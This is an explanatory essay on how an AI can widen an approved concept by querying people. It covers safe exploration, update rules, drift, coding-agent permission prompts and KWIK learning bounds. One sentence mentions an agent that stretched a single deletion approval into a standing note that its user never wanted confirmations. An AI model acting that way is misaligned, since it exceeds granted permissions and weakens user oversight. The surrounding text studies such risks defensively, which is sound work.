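*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the best-known method for pushing an edge outward. It is designed for problems where a bad trial does harm. For example, a doctor might want to find the best setting for an electrode that stimulates the spinal cord without ever trying a painful one. SafeOpt looks for the setting with the highest value while avoiding any whose value is below a safety threshold.

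1. The designers supply at least one setting that they know is safe. They also set the threshold and a limit on how fast the value can change between similar settings.
2. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses the measurements so far to give each setting a range that very probably contains its true value.
3. SafeOpt adds a new setting to the safe set if a setting already in the set guarantees it. To check this, it takes the bottom of the known setting's range and subtracts the largest drop that the limit allows over the distance between the two. The result must be at or above the threshold.
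4. Among the safe settings, SafeOpt picks out the *potential maximizers*, which could still turn out to be the best. The top of a potential maximizer's range is at least as high as the bottom of every other safe setting's range.
5. It also picks out the *expanders*. These are safe settings that would bring at least one new setting into the safe set if their true value were at the top of their range.
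6. It measures whichever potential maximizer or expander has the widest range, updates the model and repeats the process.

Suppose a dial has settings 1, 2, 3 and so on, the threshold is 2, and the value can change by at most 2 from one setting to the next. Settings 1 and 2 are already in the safe set.

| Setting | Range | Could it be the best safe setting? | Could it show that setting 3 is safe? |
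|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 to 5.8 | yes | no, because 5.8 − 4 = 1.8 |
| 2 | 3 to 4.5 | no | yes, because 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 |

SafeOpt measures setting 2 because its range is wider, even though setting 1 is certainly better. If the new measurements raise the bottom of setting 2's range to 4, setting 3 joins the safe set, since 4 − 2 = 2. An algorithm that only looked for the best safe setting would keep measuring setting 1 and never learn whether setting 3 was better. Sui and colleagues tested such an algorithm, and it sometimes got stuck for this reason.

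Another test of SafeOpt used movie recommendations, with the average rating as the threshold. For one user, SafeOpt started from *Return of the Jedi* and recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user had rated above the threshold. By its fourth recommendation, a standard algorithm without the safety rule had suggested *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had rated below the threshold.

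SafeOpt learns from noisy measurements, which in these tests were ratings already recorded in a dataset and the muscle activity of rats with spinal cord injuries. Nobody was asked whether a setting was acceptable. SafeOpt can measure a setting only by trying it, so it has to stay inside the safe set and infer what lies beyond. An AI that consults a person can describe a case outside the concept and get an answer before anything happens. It can therefore ask about distant cases directly, whereas SafeOpt can't reach a safe region if unsafe settings lie in between.

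But a measurement also gives a margin. If the value is 4 and the threshold is 2, SafeOpt can work out how far it can go, whereas a plain yes from a person could mean "perfectly fine" or "only just". An AI that borrowed SafeOpt's method would have to get the margin from somewhere else. Another weakness is that the designers have to know the limit on how fast values change. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* criticises most current methods for adding a critical setting of this kind, and instead uses the model itself to choose the most informative safe point to measure.

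### Following the plan

A bigger objection, made by Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, is that SafeOpt and similar methods explore more than they need to, because they try to learn the whole safe set even when the best decision is already known to be safe. Their alternative, GoOSE, uses an ordinary optimiser that ignores safety to suggest decisions. If a suggested decision is in the safe set, GoOSE allows it. If not, GoOSE measures safe decisions that would help to settle whether the suggested one is safe. If it can't establish that, it removes the suggestion and the optimiser makes another.

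GoOSE keeps a second, larger set of decisions that could still turn out to be safe, and the optimiser may suggest decisions only from this set. GoOSE still tests decisions at the edge of what is known to be safe, but only those that could help show whether the optimiser's suggestion is safe. In experiments, it needed significantly less data than earlier methods.

This seems the best default for an AI that asks people, because each question is about something the AI plans to do, and the user can see why it matters. But the AI learns little about cases that future tasks might need, and since its own search produces the questions, it could in principle select ones whose answers will favor its plan.

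### Asking about features

An AI can also ask about a property instead of a whole case. It would then need at most twenty questions for the burrito with twenty properties, if the answer for each property doesn't depend on the others.

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) developed this idea for a simulated robot that has to turn off a switch in another room. The quickest route would dirty a clean carpet. Other routes involve opening a door or moving boxes that may hold something fragile. The user hasn't said which of these changes are acceptable, so the robot sorts the features of its surroundings into free, locked and unknown. It treats the unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise.

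The robot first plans as if it were allowed to change everything. This plan crosses the carpet, so the robot puts the carpet on a list of features to ask about. It then plans again with the carpet locked, meaning the plan may not change it. The new plan moves a box and opens a door, so the robot adds both to the list. It keeps planning with different combinations of the listed features locked until no new ones appear. The final list contains the carpet, two boxes and one door. A third box and another door are never part of a best plan, whatever the user allows, so the robot doesn't need to ask about them.

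The user may not have time for the whole list, so Zhang and colleagues let the robot ask one question about a fixed number of features. The robot chooses the question by *minimax regret*. It works out how much worse off each possible question could leave it than the best alternative would, then asks the one with the smallest worst case.

Suppose the robot has a safe route of 15 steps, a route over the carpet of 4, and a route through the door of 9 (these numbers are invented), and may ask about only one feature. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the door is locked and the carpet would have been free. It then walks 15 steps instead of 4, a regret of 11. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is locked and the door would have been free. It then walks 15 steps instead of 9, a regret of 6, so it should ask about the carpet. Asking about a box alone would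 be pointless, because the routes that involve boxes also go through the door.

In 1,500 trials on small grids with ten randomly placed carpets, the method's advantage over random questions and a faster greedy method was largest when all ten carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about only four. When the robot could ask about nearly all of them, how it chose its questions hardly mattered.

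This robot only changes features that the user has said it may change, so a poorly chosen question wastes the user's time and leaves the robot with a slower route, but doesn't make it less safe. This is an advantage over schemes that use the same calculation to choose both what to ask and what to do.

Like the query triggers, this method can't help with a feature the robot doesn't represent. Zhang and colleagues also mostly assume the permissions are independent. They mention a user who doesn't mind open interior doors as long as the exterior doors stay closed. Allowing for such conditions greatly increases the number of plans the robot has to consider.

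A follow-up paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), covers the case where the robot knows of no safe route when it starts. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a permitted route or can show that there isn't one. In the paper's example, one route changes features 1 and 2 and the other changes features 1 and 3. Feature 1 has a 50% chance of being free to change, and the other two have a 60% chance each.

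Asking about feature 1 first takes 1.7 questions on average, because both routes need that feature, so a no rules out both and ends the questioning. Starting with the feature most likely to get a yes takes 2.24. A robot that only looks for permission will tend to overlook questions like the one about feature 1, which are worth asking because of what a no would rule out.

### Finding examples of a rare concept

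An AI that hardly knows the concept needs a set of examples before any of these rules are much use. Random sampling is a poor way to collect them because most things aren't examples of most concepts. If a robot puts two objects in random places, one will rarely be above the other. For seven of the nine spatial concepts that Bobu and colleagues studied, random scenes gave an average of 0.08 positive examples for every negative one. At that rate, a person would have to label about 1,350 scenes to find 100 positives. Positives would presumably be much rarer if the concept were a decent burrito and the samples were random things wrapped in a tortilla.

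In *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents*, Soni, Thakur and colleagues (2022) got round this by searching near examples they already had. Their system, PRESCA, works in a simple version of *Minecraft*, where an agent has to deliver a ladder. The user wants it to stay out of a storage area, but the agent sees only images and has no concept of a storage area. Soni and colleagues assumed that the concept is true in only a small share of situations and that, where it is true, it is usually also true a few actions earlier or later.

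PRESCA finds its first positive examples by using a concept it already recognises. The agent can only pick up a broken ladder inside the storage area, so the moment just before it gets one is a positive example of being in the storage area. The agent then takes a few random steps from there, and PRESCA asks the user about the situations the agent passes through. Random sampling is fine for negative examples, since nearly all the situations it produces will be negative.

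PRESCA needed 303 labels when it started from the broken ladder. When it started from concepts further removed from the storage area, it needed 381 or 382 labels, plus 15 or 30 images on which the user marked the relevant part. A version that learned the intermediate concepts only from labels needed 527 and 689. The trained agents delivered the ladder and avoided the storage area on all ten maps. A program gave all the answers, and Soni and colleagues didn't measure how many labels purely random questions would have needed.

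Like ACE, their agent collected situations by exploring freely, which a conservative AI could do only in simulation. Otherwise, searching near known positives suits a conservative AI well, because it starts with approved examples and can most easily describe nearby cases to a person. But the AI then finds only more of what it already has. If all the approved burritos contain beef, small variations on them may never include a bean burrito, so the AI should still ask about some cases further away.

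### Labels, demonstrations and choices

People can give answers other than yes or no. Bobu and colleagues compared several ways of teaching a robot concepts such as "near", "above" and "upright".

| Form of query | What the person does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Label | says whether a scene made by the robot shows the concept | 100 take an expert 2 minutes |
| Demonstration | arranges the objects to make an example | 100 take an expert 10 minutes |
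| Question about features | says, for example, whether absolute or relative position matters | three questions sped up learning for all nine concepts |

The robot learned more from each demonstration than from each label for a randomly generated scene, mainly because a person giving demonstrations can provide as many positives as negatives. The exceptions were "near" and "forward", for which random scenes already contained plenty of positives. With the feature questions added, accuracy levelled off after 200 to 300 demonstrations, which would take the expert 20 to 30 minutes.

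The researchers then tried to make the quicker labels more informative. The robot could pick a scene at random, generate one that scored exactly 0.5 under its current concept (on a scale from 0 to 1), or slightly change a scene that the person had already labeled positive. No single method was best for every concept, but a random mixture of the first two was the most consistently helpful. Adding variations on known positives helped further, especially when there were few labels. With these methods, accuracy could reach about 80% after 500 labels, which took the expert ten minutes.

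That is a good result for ten minutes of labeling, but half the test scenes were positive, so guessing would have scored 50%. An AI that is wrong about one case in five is far from safe enough to make burritos. The answers came from a program that knew the correct definition of each concept, and only the labeling times came from a person.

The question about absolute or relative position has the person choose between two interpretations, much like the pair of images that let an agent in CoinRun learn whether its goal was the coin or the right-hand wall. One answer can settle what hundreds of labels would only suggest. But someone has to think of both interpretations first, and Bobu and colleagues wrote their three questions themselves. When the AI has two good candidates, it should ask the person to choose between them. Labels are more useful when the AI can't identify what it might be missing,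 and a demonstration can reveal something its questions would never have covered.

### Questions that people can answer

All of these methods work better if the person knows the answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot learning how fast a user wants it to move when it reaches for a plate. At first, the robot treats all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely to be right. Asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second would rule out half the range if the user could answer reliably, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart, so the answer is close to random.

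They trace the problem to a popular selection method that aims to rule out as many hypotheses as possible. By that method's own measure, a question with two identical options is among the best a robot can ask. They replace the measure with information gain:

value of a question = the robot's uncertainty about the answer − the person's own uncertainty about the answer

Suppose the robot thinks either answer is equally likely, so it has 1 bit of uncertainty. If the person would choose at random, they also have 1 bit of uncertainty, and their answer gives the robot no information. If the person is sure, their answer gives the robot the full bit. For example, the robot could ask about 2 and 8 metres per second. If people prefer whichever speed is closer to their ideal, this question divides the range at the same point as one about 4.9 and 5.1, and most people could answer it.

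In simulations the robot learned faster with information gain, and users found its questions easier. Bıyık and colleagues also subtract a penalty from each question's value, such as for the time it takes to answer, and show that the robot should stop asking once every question's penalty exceeds its value.

The form of the answer matters too. In a user study for *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), people found it slightly but consistently easier to choose between two options, with "about equal" as a third answer, than to give their preference on a scale. There was no statistically significant difference between the two formats in what the robot learned.

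A robot learning someone's preferences can swap a hard question for an easier one, but a conservative AI often needs permission for one particular case. Cases near the boundary of a concept tend to be hard for people too, particularly if the AI generated them to be as uncertain as possible. If a burrito recipe calls for an ingredient the user has never heard of, the user may be as unsure as the AI, so asking about it would have almost no value as measured by information gain. The AI can leave the ingredient out, which is safe but doesn't widen the concept. Or it can ask an easier question, such as whether any ingredient approved by a food regulator is acceptable, but a yes would permit far more than the one ingredient it needs.

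## What one answer changes in the concept

When a user approves a corn tortilla, the AI still has to work out what else it may do without asking. The user may have meant this one burrito, any burrito in a corn tortilla, or any burrito in a flatbread. The AI therefore needs an update rule, which turns an answer about one case into a new boundary.

### Four update rules

After a yes, the AI could do any of the following:

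1. Accept the approved case and nothing else.
2. Accept every case within a set distance of the approved one.
3. Discard the hypotheses that the answer contradicts, then accept every case that all the survivors include.
4. Ask the labeler for a reason and accept every case that the reason covers.

In the number example, suppose the AI keeps all four hypotheses, including the bare list, and asks whether 9 belongs. The labeler says yes.

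| Update rule | New numbers the AI accepts | 15 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| This case only | 9 | ask | ask |
| Within a distance of 1 from 9 | 8, 9, 10 | ask | ask |
| Surviving hypotheses agree | 7, 9, 11, 15, 17 | accept | ask |
| Stated reason, "it's odd" | all other odd numbers | accept | accept |

The yes to 9 rules out "prime from 3 to 19" and the bare list, which both exclude it. "Odd" and "odd from 3 to 19" remain possible. Both include 15, so under the third rule the AI accepts 15 without asking. Only "odd" includes 21, so the AI still has to ask about 21.

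The first rule is the safest, but it's of little use to an AI that makes physical things. No two burritos are identical, so a yes to one never strictly applies to another. The second rule relies on local generalization, the assumption that an answer for one case is nearly right for sufficiently similar cases. Here it includes 8 and 10, which every hypothesis excludes.

A stated reason can settle many cases at once, but it often covers more than the labeler had in mind. The reason "it's odd" also admits 9^999. If a user approves the corn tortilla "because it has no gluten," that reason also applies to a sheet of plastic. People tend to mention what was in doubt and leave out what they take for granted. It's safer to use the reason as evidence about which hypotheses are right, and to accept a case only if the remaining hypotheses also agree on it.

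### What a wrong answer costs

Suppose the labeler was thinking of primes and said yes to 9 by mistake. Under the third rule, the AI discards the correct hypothesis and starts accepting 15 too. Correct answers about 7, 11 and 17 won't reveal the error, because "odd from 3 to 19" includes all of them. A question about 15 would reveal it, but the AI no longer has any reason to ask one. Under the first rule, the same mistake would add only 9 to the concept.

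Now suppose the labeler was thinking of odd numbers and wrongly said no to 9. Only "prime from 3 to 19" and the bare list still fit. Both exclude 15 and 21, so the AI drops those numbers without asking. It may never find out that it was wrong, but it also never makes anything the labeler would reject. A user who wonders why the AI never offers 15 can still correct it.

Wrong noes aren't always this harmless. Suppose the labeler means primes, and the AI's hypotheses are "odd", "odd from 3 to 19", "prime from 3 to 19" and "written without the digits 4, 7 or 8". A mistaken no to 7 eliminates the first three and leaves only the rule about digits, so the AI begins to accept 9 and 10. Designers can prevent this by never letting a no add to the set of accepted cases, but the AI then has to ask some extra questions.

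### "Allow once" and "always allow" in coding agents

Some coding agents let the user choose an update rule along with the answer. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* documents how this works in Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In an example from the current documentation, Anthropic shows the agent asking to run a project's tests with the command `npm test`. The user has four options:

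- "Yes" covers this command once.
- "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *" covers every command that starts with `npm test`, since the asterisk stands for any text.
- "Yes, and switch to auto mode" has a classifier review the agent's actions instead of the user.
- "No" refuses the command.

The second option works like a distance rule that treats commands as similar if they begin with the same words, which is convenient but fairly crude. `git log *` allows only one kind of git command, while `git *` allows all of them. `devbox run *` is meant for starting programs inside a development environment, but it also matches `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes files. `git * main` also matches commands with an option that makes git run another program. An earlier version of the documentation included `git * main` in its sample configuration, and Claude Code now warns about this rule at startup.

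Anthropic limits how much a single yes can permit in Claude Code. The prompt offers lasting approval only when it can show everything the approval would allow. If a user gives lasting approval to two commands joined together, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each one that needs approval. A rule like `find *` doesn't cover uses of `find` that delete files. An approval never covers writes to protected locations, except in sessions where the user can bypass permissions altogether.

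The program around the model enforces these rules, so the model can't treat a yes as permitting more than the saved rule does. This avoids the mistake in *The Memory Trap*, where an agent turned permission for one deletion into a note that its user never wanted to confirm anything. A user can send the model a comment with a one-time yes or no, but not with an answer that saves a rule. A reason given in a comment can therefore influence what the agent tries without changing what the program permits.

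That prompt lets the user approve a command permanently, but a refusal applies only once. To refuse a command permanently, the user has to write a deny rule, which overrides every allow rule, however specific. This precedence makes sense because wrongly allowing a command can do more harm than wrongly refusing one. But a user who only answers prompts like this one can expand what the agent may do and never narrow it.

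Google's *Policy engine*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Gemini CLI, describes a rule that also depends on how closely the user was supervising the agent. The agent's four modes, from least to most permissive, are `plan`, which only allows reading, `default`, `autoEdit`, and `yolo`, which approves everything. If the user chooses "Allow for all future sessions", the approval applies to the current mode and any more permissive ones, so an approval given in `autoEdit` doesn't carry over to `default`, where the user expects more questions.

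Some of these distinctions are recent. The code editor Zed used to have a single setting that let its agent take every action without asking. Newer versions have rules for individual tools, according to Zed's *Tool Permissions*.

### Making several answers necessary

Under the third update rule, a single answer can move the boundary a very long way, as a yes to 21 does. In *Open-Category Classification*, the forum user TurnTrout proposed a classifier whose boundary moves only as examples accumulate. It can label an input "unknown", and it pays a penalty for the share of all possible inputs that it assigns to a known class. Training then tries to minimise a sum:

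total loss = errors on labeled examples + penalty for complexity + penalty for volume

In the number example, suppose only the numbers from 1 to 100 are possible. A rule is penalized 1 point for each number it accepts and 1 point for each labeled example it gets wrong. Each rule also has a complexity penalty, made up for this example.

| Rule | Numbers accepted | Complexity | Loss before asking | After a yes to 9 | After a yes to 9 and 15 |
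|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | 50 | 1 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Odd from 3 to 19 | 9 | 2 | 11 | 11 | **11** |
| Prime from 3 to 19 | 7 | 2.5 | **9.5** | **10.5** | 11.5 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

The classifier starts with the primes. After the yes to 9, it keeps them and treats 9 as an error, because one error adds less to the penalty than a wider rule would. After the yes to 15, it switches to "odd from 3 to 19". A further yes to 21 would add only 1 point to that rule's penalty, so the classifier still wouldn't switch to "all odd numbers", which has a far higher penalty.

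The volume penalty has to be added to the other terms. A commenter under the post first considered multiplying it by the error, then noticed that with multiplication a classifier could get zero loss by calling everything unknown.

This tolerance for errors limits the damage from one mistaken yes. But the AI also needs a separate record of individual approvals. Without one, it would ask about 9, hear yes and still treat 9 as unknown. Noes are a bigger problem. If someone rejects a burrito that closely resembles the approved ones, adding an exception makes the rule more complex, so the classifier may ignore the rejection. Designers would have to penalize mistakes on noes much more heavily than mistakes on yeses.

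Measuring the volume is also difficult. For a decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of simple tests, a program can count exactly how many possible inputs end up in each class. For images and neural networks, there are far too many inputs to count. TurnTrout favours compressing each image into a shorter list of numbers, treating the list as a point in space, and probing inwards from the edge of that space until the classifier recognises something. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface, so the inside needs little checking. But the number of probes still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The post suggests trying the idea first on very small input spaces and doesn't report any experiments.

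### Drift

Widening can also go wrong gradually. Suppose the original burritos have a spiciness of 100 on the scale from 1 to 1,000, and each approval allows anything less than 50 away. The AI asks about 150 and the user says yes, so it may now serve anything below 200. It asks about 200, then 250, and so on. After ten approvals it has reached 600, although no step was larger than 50. In general, if each approval covers cases up to distance r, then n approvals at successive edges can extend the concept to a distance of n × r from the original examples. The AI can then go almost another r without asking.

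The distance isn't an error in itself. If the user's real limit is 420 and they judge each burrito on its own, they will say yes to 400 and no to 450, so the AI can go wrong only between 420 and 450. But a user who compares each burrito with the previous one may never say no, because 450 is barely hotter than 400, and 500 barely hotter than 450.

Drift can also happen in properties that nobody is asking about. Approving a burrito with a spiciness of 150 may also allow one with slightly more salt. If the next proposal starts from that saltier burrito, and the user only pays attention to the spice, the salt can increase a little with every question.

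One remedy is to measure distance from the original examples. The AI might follow the usual rule up to a spiciness of 300, and treat any yes beyond that as approving only that burrito. A similar idea on Arbital is that a conservative AI should stay near the centre of what people have already approved. But the centre has to be that of the original examples, because the centre of the ten burritos approved above has also drifted, to an average spiciness of 375.

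In a gentler version, each approval covers less distance than the one before. Suppose the original examples cover a distance of 50, the first yes covers 25, the next covers 12.5, and so on. The total never reaches 100, so the AI could ask about cases at the edge forever without reaching a spiciness of 200. It could still ask about a spiciness of 600 directly, and the user would then see how big the change was.

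Both versions discard some information. A careful yes at 600 is as good as a careful yes at 100, and someone who really likes very hot burritos will have to answer many unnecessary questions. Discarding information is worthwhile only if later answers are less reliable than the first ones, or if the user can't be expected to notice gradual changes.

The AI could instead show the user a distant case beside the originals. After every five approvals, for instance, it might present the latest burrito next to one of the first five and ask whether both are still acceptable. It could then move at most 5 × r between checks. If the user rejects the new one, the AI has to find out which earlier approvals to withdraw. It can ask about the middle of the chain and keep halving, which would take about four more questions for ten approvals if the burritos became too hot at a single point. This seems the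 most useful of the remedies because it gets new information from the user, but it works only for differences that the user can see or understand.

Approvals could also expire. In Claude Code, permission to modify files ends with the session, while an approved shell command can stay approved in a repository permanently. Expiry returns the AI to its original boundary, which limits how long a mistaken approval can do damage. It doesn't limit how far the concept can drift before the approvals expire, and the user has to answer many of the same questions again. The AI also shouldn't be able to renew only its latest approval, because it would then keep the burrito at 600 after the approvals that led there had expired. A renewal should include a comparison with the originals.

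### Widening without new labels

All of these schemes rely on people to keep answering questions. In the post *Implications of automated ontology identification*, Alex Flint and co-authors considered what would follow if an AI could widen a concept by itself, from a finite set of labels, without ever accepting a wrong case. The post responds to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) on getting truthful answers from an AI whose predictions might show a future that looks good but is actually bad. In the report's running example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people want to know whether the diamond will still be there after the AI carries out a plan they can't understand.

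Ontology identification means finding the parts of an AI's internal model that correspond to human concepts, such as "the diamond is in the vault". Flint and colleagues suppose that an algorithm can do this automatically, using labels only from an "easy set" of cases that people can judge perfectly. They require that it never answer yes when the true answer is no, and that it answer yes to at least one case outside the easy set.

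Both requirements are needed to make the problem interesting. Without the first, the algorithm could answer at random, and without the second, it could memorise the labeled cases and refuse everything else, which is the "this case only" update rule.

An algorithm that meets both requirements can then feed on its own output:

1. It starts with the easy set and finds at least one new case that it can safely accept.
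2. The old and new accepted cases are combined. Neither group contains a false acceptance, so the combination doesn't either.
3. The algorithm treats the new cases as labels, trains a new model on the larger set and repeats the process.

If training can always produce a model with the information needed for the next step, the process can stop only when it has answered every case correctly. A few labels from people would then have been enough to extend the concept to every case. Flint and colleagues don't prove that the process would reach that point, but they find even the possibility suspicious.

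Flint and colleagues are suspicious of automatic widening because people extend their concepts according to what they care about. One of them was at a paragliding event that divided pilots into licensed and unlicensed when a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The organisers had several reasonable ways to fit the pilot into their system and chose one that suited their goals. An algorithm that always extended concepts correctly would need information about such goals, but its labels were only answers to factual questions. An algorithm that stopped before reaching such a case would need the same information to determine where to stop. Flint and colleagues conclude that automatic widening with an absolute safety guarantee is probably impossible, though they say they have no formal proof.

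The simplest objection in the discussion under the post is that a system can't create information out of nothing, so if the original labels don't determine an answer, labels derived from them won't either. The authors' side answered that nobody knows how much information the original labels contain, and that the repeated steps might just be a slow way of extracting it all. Asking a person is different because a new answer can add information that wasn't in the original labels.

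Another commenter imagined two situations with identical labels but different right answers to some further case. A system that must never be wrong has to refuse that case in both situations. The authors' side objected that the same argument would make it impossible to learn to tell cats from dogs. This objection seems too hasty, because an ordinary cat-and-dog classifier doesn't have to guarantee that it never makes a mistake.

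Weakening the guarantee lets errors build up. One commenter described a system with 20 two-way switches, which have about a million possible settings, half of them safe. If the system makes one mistake in every 1,024 decisions and adds one setting at a time, its chance of labeling them all correctly is about 1 in 10^223. Training several models and accepting only the cases they all accept would help if their mistakes were independent. But they might all wrongly accept the same cases, and then adding more models wouldn't help.

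A system can also meet the requirement to accept at least one new case without learning much. Suppose it classifies essays by topic and already handles short, simple ones. It could meet the requirement by deleting one blank space from the end of an essay and trying again. Each round would let it classify a few more essays correctly, and it could continue forever while learning only to ignore blank spaces. The authors' side agreed that a better requirement might be to solve some percentage of the remaining cases.

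A commenter suggested that the paradox comes entirely from treating the system's guesses as being as reliable as the original examples. If confidence falls as the system moves away from those examples, the widening eventually stops. The authors' side approved of this answer. It is much like shrinking the range of cases each approval covers to control drift, and it is more clearly justified here because no person has checked the new cases.

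Other commenters doubted that a system needs to know much about human values to stop. It could refuse to judge any pilot who has a licence without experience, or experience without a licence. It could also label hard cases "ambiguous", and a planner could then choose a plan that leaves the diamond unambiguously in the vault.

The authors' side replied with an example about surgery on a pet dog. Moving or rotating the dog is harmless, but a procedure that turned every molecule in its body into its mirror image would leave it unable to digest any food on Earth, so it would starve. The same procedure wouldn't harm a diamond. A system can't tell from geometry alone that one change is dangerous for the dog and the others aren't, so it needs to know what people value about dogs. An owner who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would probably see a healthy-looking dog and say yes.

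## How many questions a guarantee of safety requires

An AI that can't safely widen its concept by itself has to keep asking people. For several simplified settings, learning theorists have worked out whether the questions ever end. The number of questions depends mostly on what the designers assume about the concept before the AI starts asking.

### Learning without a single mistake

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, defined the strictest of these settings, KWIK learning. The learner starts with a known set of hypotheses, one of which is correct. Cases arrive one at a time, and an adversary may choose them. The learner either classifies each case or says "I don't know", and it sees the right answer only when it says "I don't know". It fails if it classifies even one case wrongly, or if it says "I don't know" more often than a limit that holds for every possible sequence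 of cases.

With a finite set of hypotheses and reliable answers, the disagreement trigger limits how often the learner says "I don't know". The learner says it only when two remaining hypotheses disagree about a case. They can't both be right, so the answer eliminates at least one of them, and it never eliminates the correct one. A learner that starts with |H| hypotheses can therefore say "I don't know" at most |H| − 1 times before only the correct one is left.

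The number example has four hypotheses, so the AI needs at most three questions. It needs all three if the labeler means "odd" and the cases arrive in the order 7, 9, 21. The yes to 7 rules out the bare list, the yes to 9 rules out the primes, and the yes to 21 rules out "odd from 3 to 19". Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016) show in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* that no deterministic learner that may never make a mistake has a better worst case than this one. An AI that can choose its questions may finish much sooner, as in the search for a user's spice limit.

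Li and colleagues give an example in which narrowing the hypotheses greatly reduces the number of answers needed. A bar has 20 regulars. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain other regular is there to keep the peace. The owner wants to predict which groups will fight. If she knows nothing about the cause, she may have to see all 1,048,576 possible groups. If she knows that there is one troublemaker and one peacemaker, there are only 20 × 19 = 380 hypotheses, and she needs at most 379 answers.

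Even some very simple concepts require many questions. Suppose a burrito is decent if it meets every requirement on an unknown list, and the requirements concern twenty yes-or-no properties. Li and colleagues note that for *n* properties, the number of "I don't know"s can grow at least as fast as 2^(*n*/2), which is 1,024 for twenty properties.

Nearly all of those answers would be noes. The AI can start by requiring every feature of its first approved burrito. Each yes to a burrito that breaks some of these requirements shows that at least one of them was unnecessary, so there can be at most about twenty yeses. A learner that guesses "no" whenever it is unsure makes at most 21 mistakes, all of them false rejections.

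A conservative AI is usually allowed to refuse, whereas a KWIK learner has to classify every case. If refusing is harmless, an AI that makes only what people have already approved needs no questions to be safe. The KWIK limit applies to an AI that must be safe and also recognise every acceptable case.

The AI needs to ask more questions when answers vary. To estimate the share of people who would accept a certain burrito to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, it needs 185 questions about that burrito alone, according to Li and colleagues' formula for estimating the bias of a coin. When each hypothesis gives probabilities instead of definite answers, one answer rarely rules out a hypothesis. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) describes a learner for this case. Its limit on the number of questions grows slightly faster than the number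 of hypotheses, and with the inverse square of the allowed error.

### What a few mistakes buy

*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) points out that forbidding all mistakes amounts to giving a wrong answer an infinite penalty. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010) asked how many fewer times a learner would have to say "I don't know" if it were allowed a few mistakes.

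Suppose there are a million hypotheses and the learner may make one mistake. For each case, it counts how many hypotheses predict yes and how many predict no. If the smaller group has at least 1,000 members, the learner says "I don't know". The correct answer then eliminates at least 1,000 hypotheses, so this can happen at most 1,000 times. If the smaller group has fewer than 1,000 members, the learner goes with the majority. If the majority is wrong, fewer than 1,000 hypotheses survive, and the learner then uses the ordinary KWIK rule to avoid further mistakes. In total, it says "I don't know" at most 2,000 times, and a refinement lowers this limit to about 1,400.

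With *k* mistakes allowed, the limit is (*k* + 1) × |H|^(1/(*k* + 1)).

| Mistakes allowed | Limit on "I don't know"s for a million hypotheses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 20 | 0 |

Sayedi and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Someone with one egg has to try every floor in turn, but someone with two can skip floors and, when the first egg breaks, use the second to test the floors just skipped.

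These savings are hard to use in a conservative AI, because the one permitted mistake might be accepting a burrito that contains ricin. Sayedi and colleagues also assume that the learner sees the right answer after every case, including those it didn't ask about. An AI may find out that it wrongly accepted a burrito when somebody falls ill, but it may never find out that it wrongly refused one.

### When no hypothesis is correct

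The KWIK limit on questions still holds if the correct hypothesis is missing from the set, but the AI's own answers are no longer guaranteed to be right. The AI will still stop asking questions, and it can then make mistakes. It will notice the problem only if people's answers happen to eliminate every hypothesis it has. Li and colleagues left open how to handle a missing hypothesis.

Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, relaxed the definition of KWIK learning to allow the best available hypothesis to be slightly wrong. They found that this can make learning substantially slower, even for simple problems.

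For yes-or-no concepts, Zhang and Chaudhuri consider labels that follow some hypothesis in the set except in at most *l* cases. They prove that for some finite sets of hypotheses, an adversary can force any learner that asks only finitely many questions to make at least *l* mistakes. For example, suppose the AI's only hypothesis is "odd", and the labels can have three exceptions among infinitely many numbers. The adversary can wait until the AI classifies a number without asking and then make that number an exception. It can do this three times, and the AI can prevent it only by asking about every new number forever.

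In practice, the correct hypothesis is probably often missing. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) gives the example of a neural network that learns from human annotators' feedback on its actions. It would be unreasonable to assume that some setting of the network reproduces the annotators' choices exactly. The paper sketches a proof that the number of questions must then grow with a measure of how complex the set of possible policies is, even if one of those policies performs as well as the annotators.

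A larger set of hypotheses is more likely to include the right one, but it also raises the limit on how many questions the AI may need to ask. The Alignment Forum post *reliable prediction* adds that it is hard to prove any KWIK limit for sets more complicated than a small finite list or a class of linear rules. Designers who want a guarantee for a realistic AI therefore need some other assumption.

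### Multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) lets the AI make many mistakes as long as they do little enough harm. At each of T steps, the AI faces a situation and either chooses an action or asks the labeler, whom the paper calls a mentor. The labeler replies with the action they would take, and the AI takes it. Refusing to act is not automatically safe in this setting, so it suits an AI that drives a car or assists in surgery.

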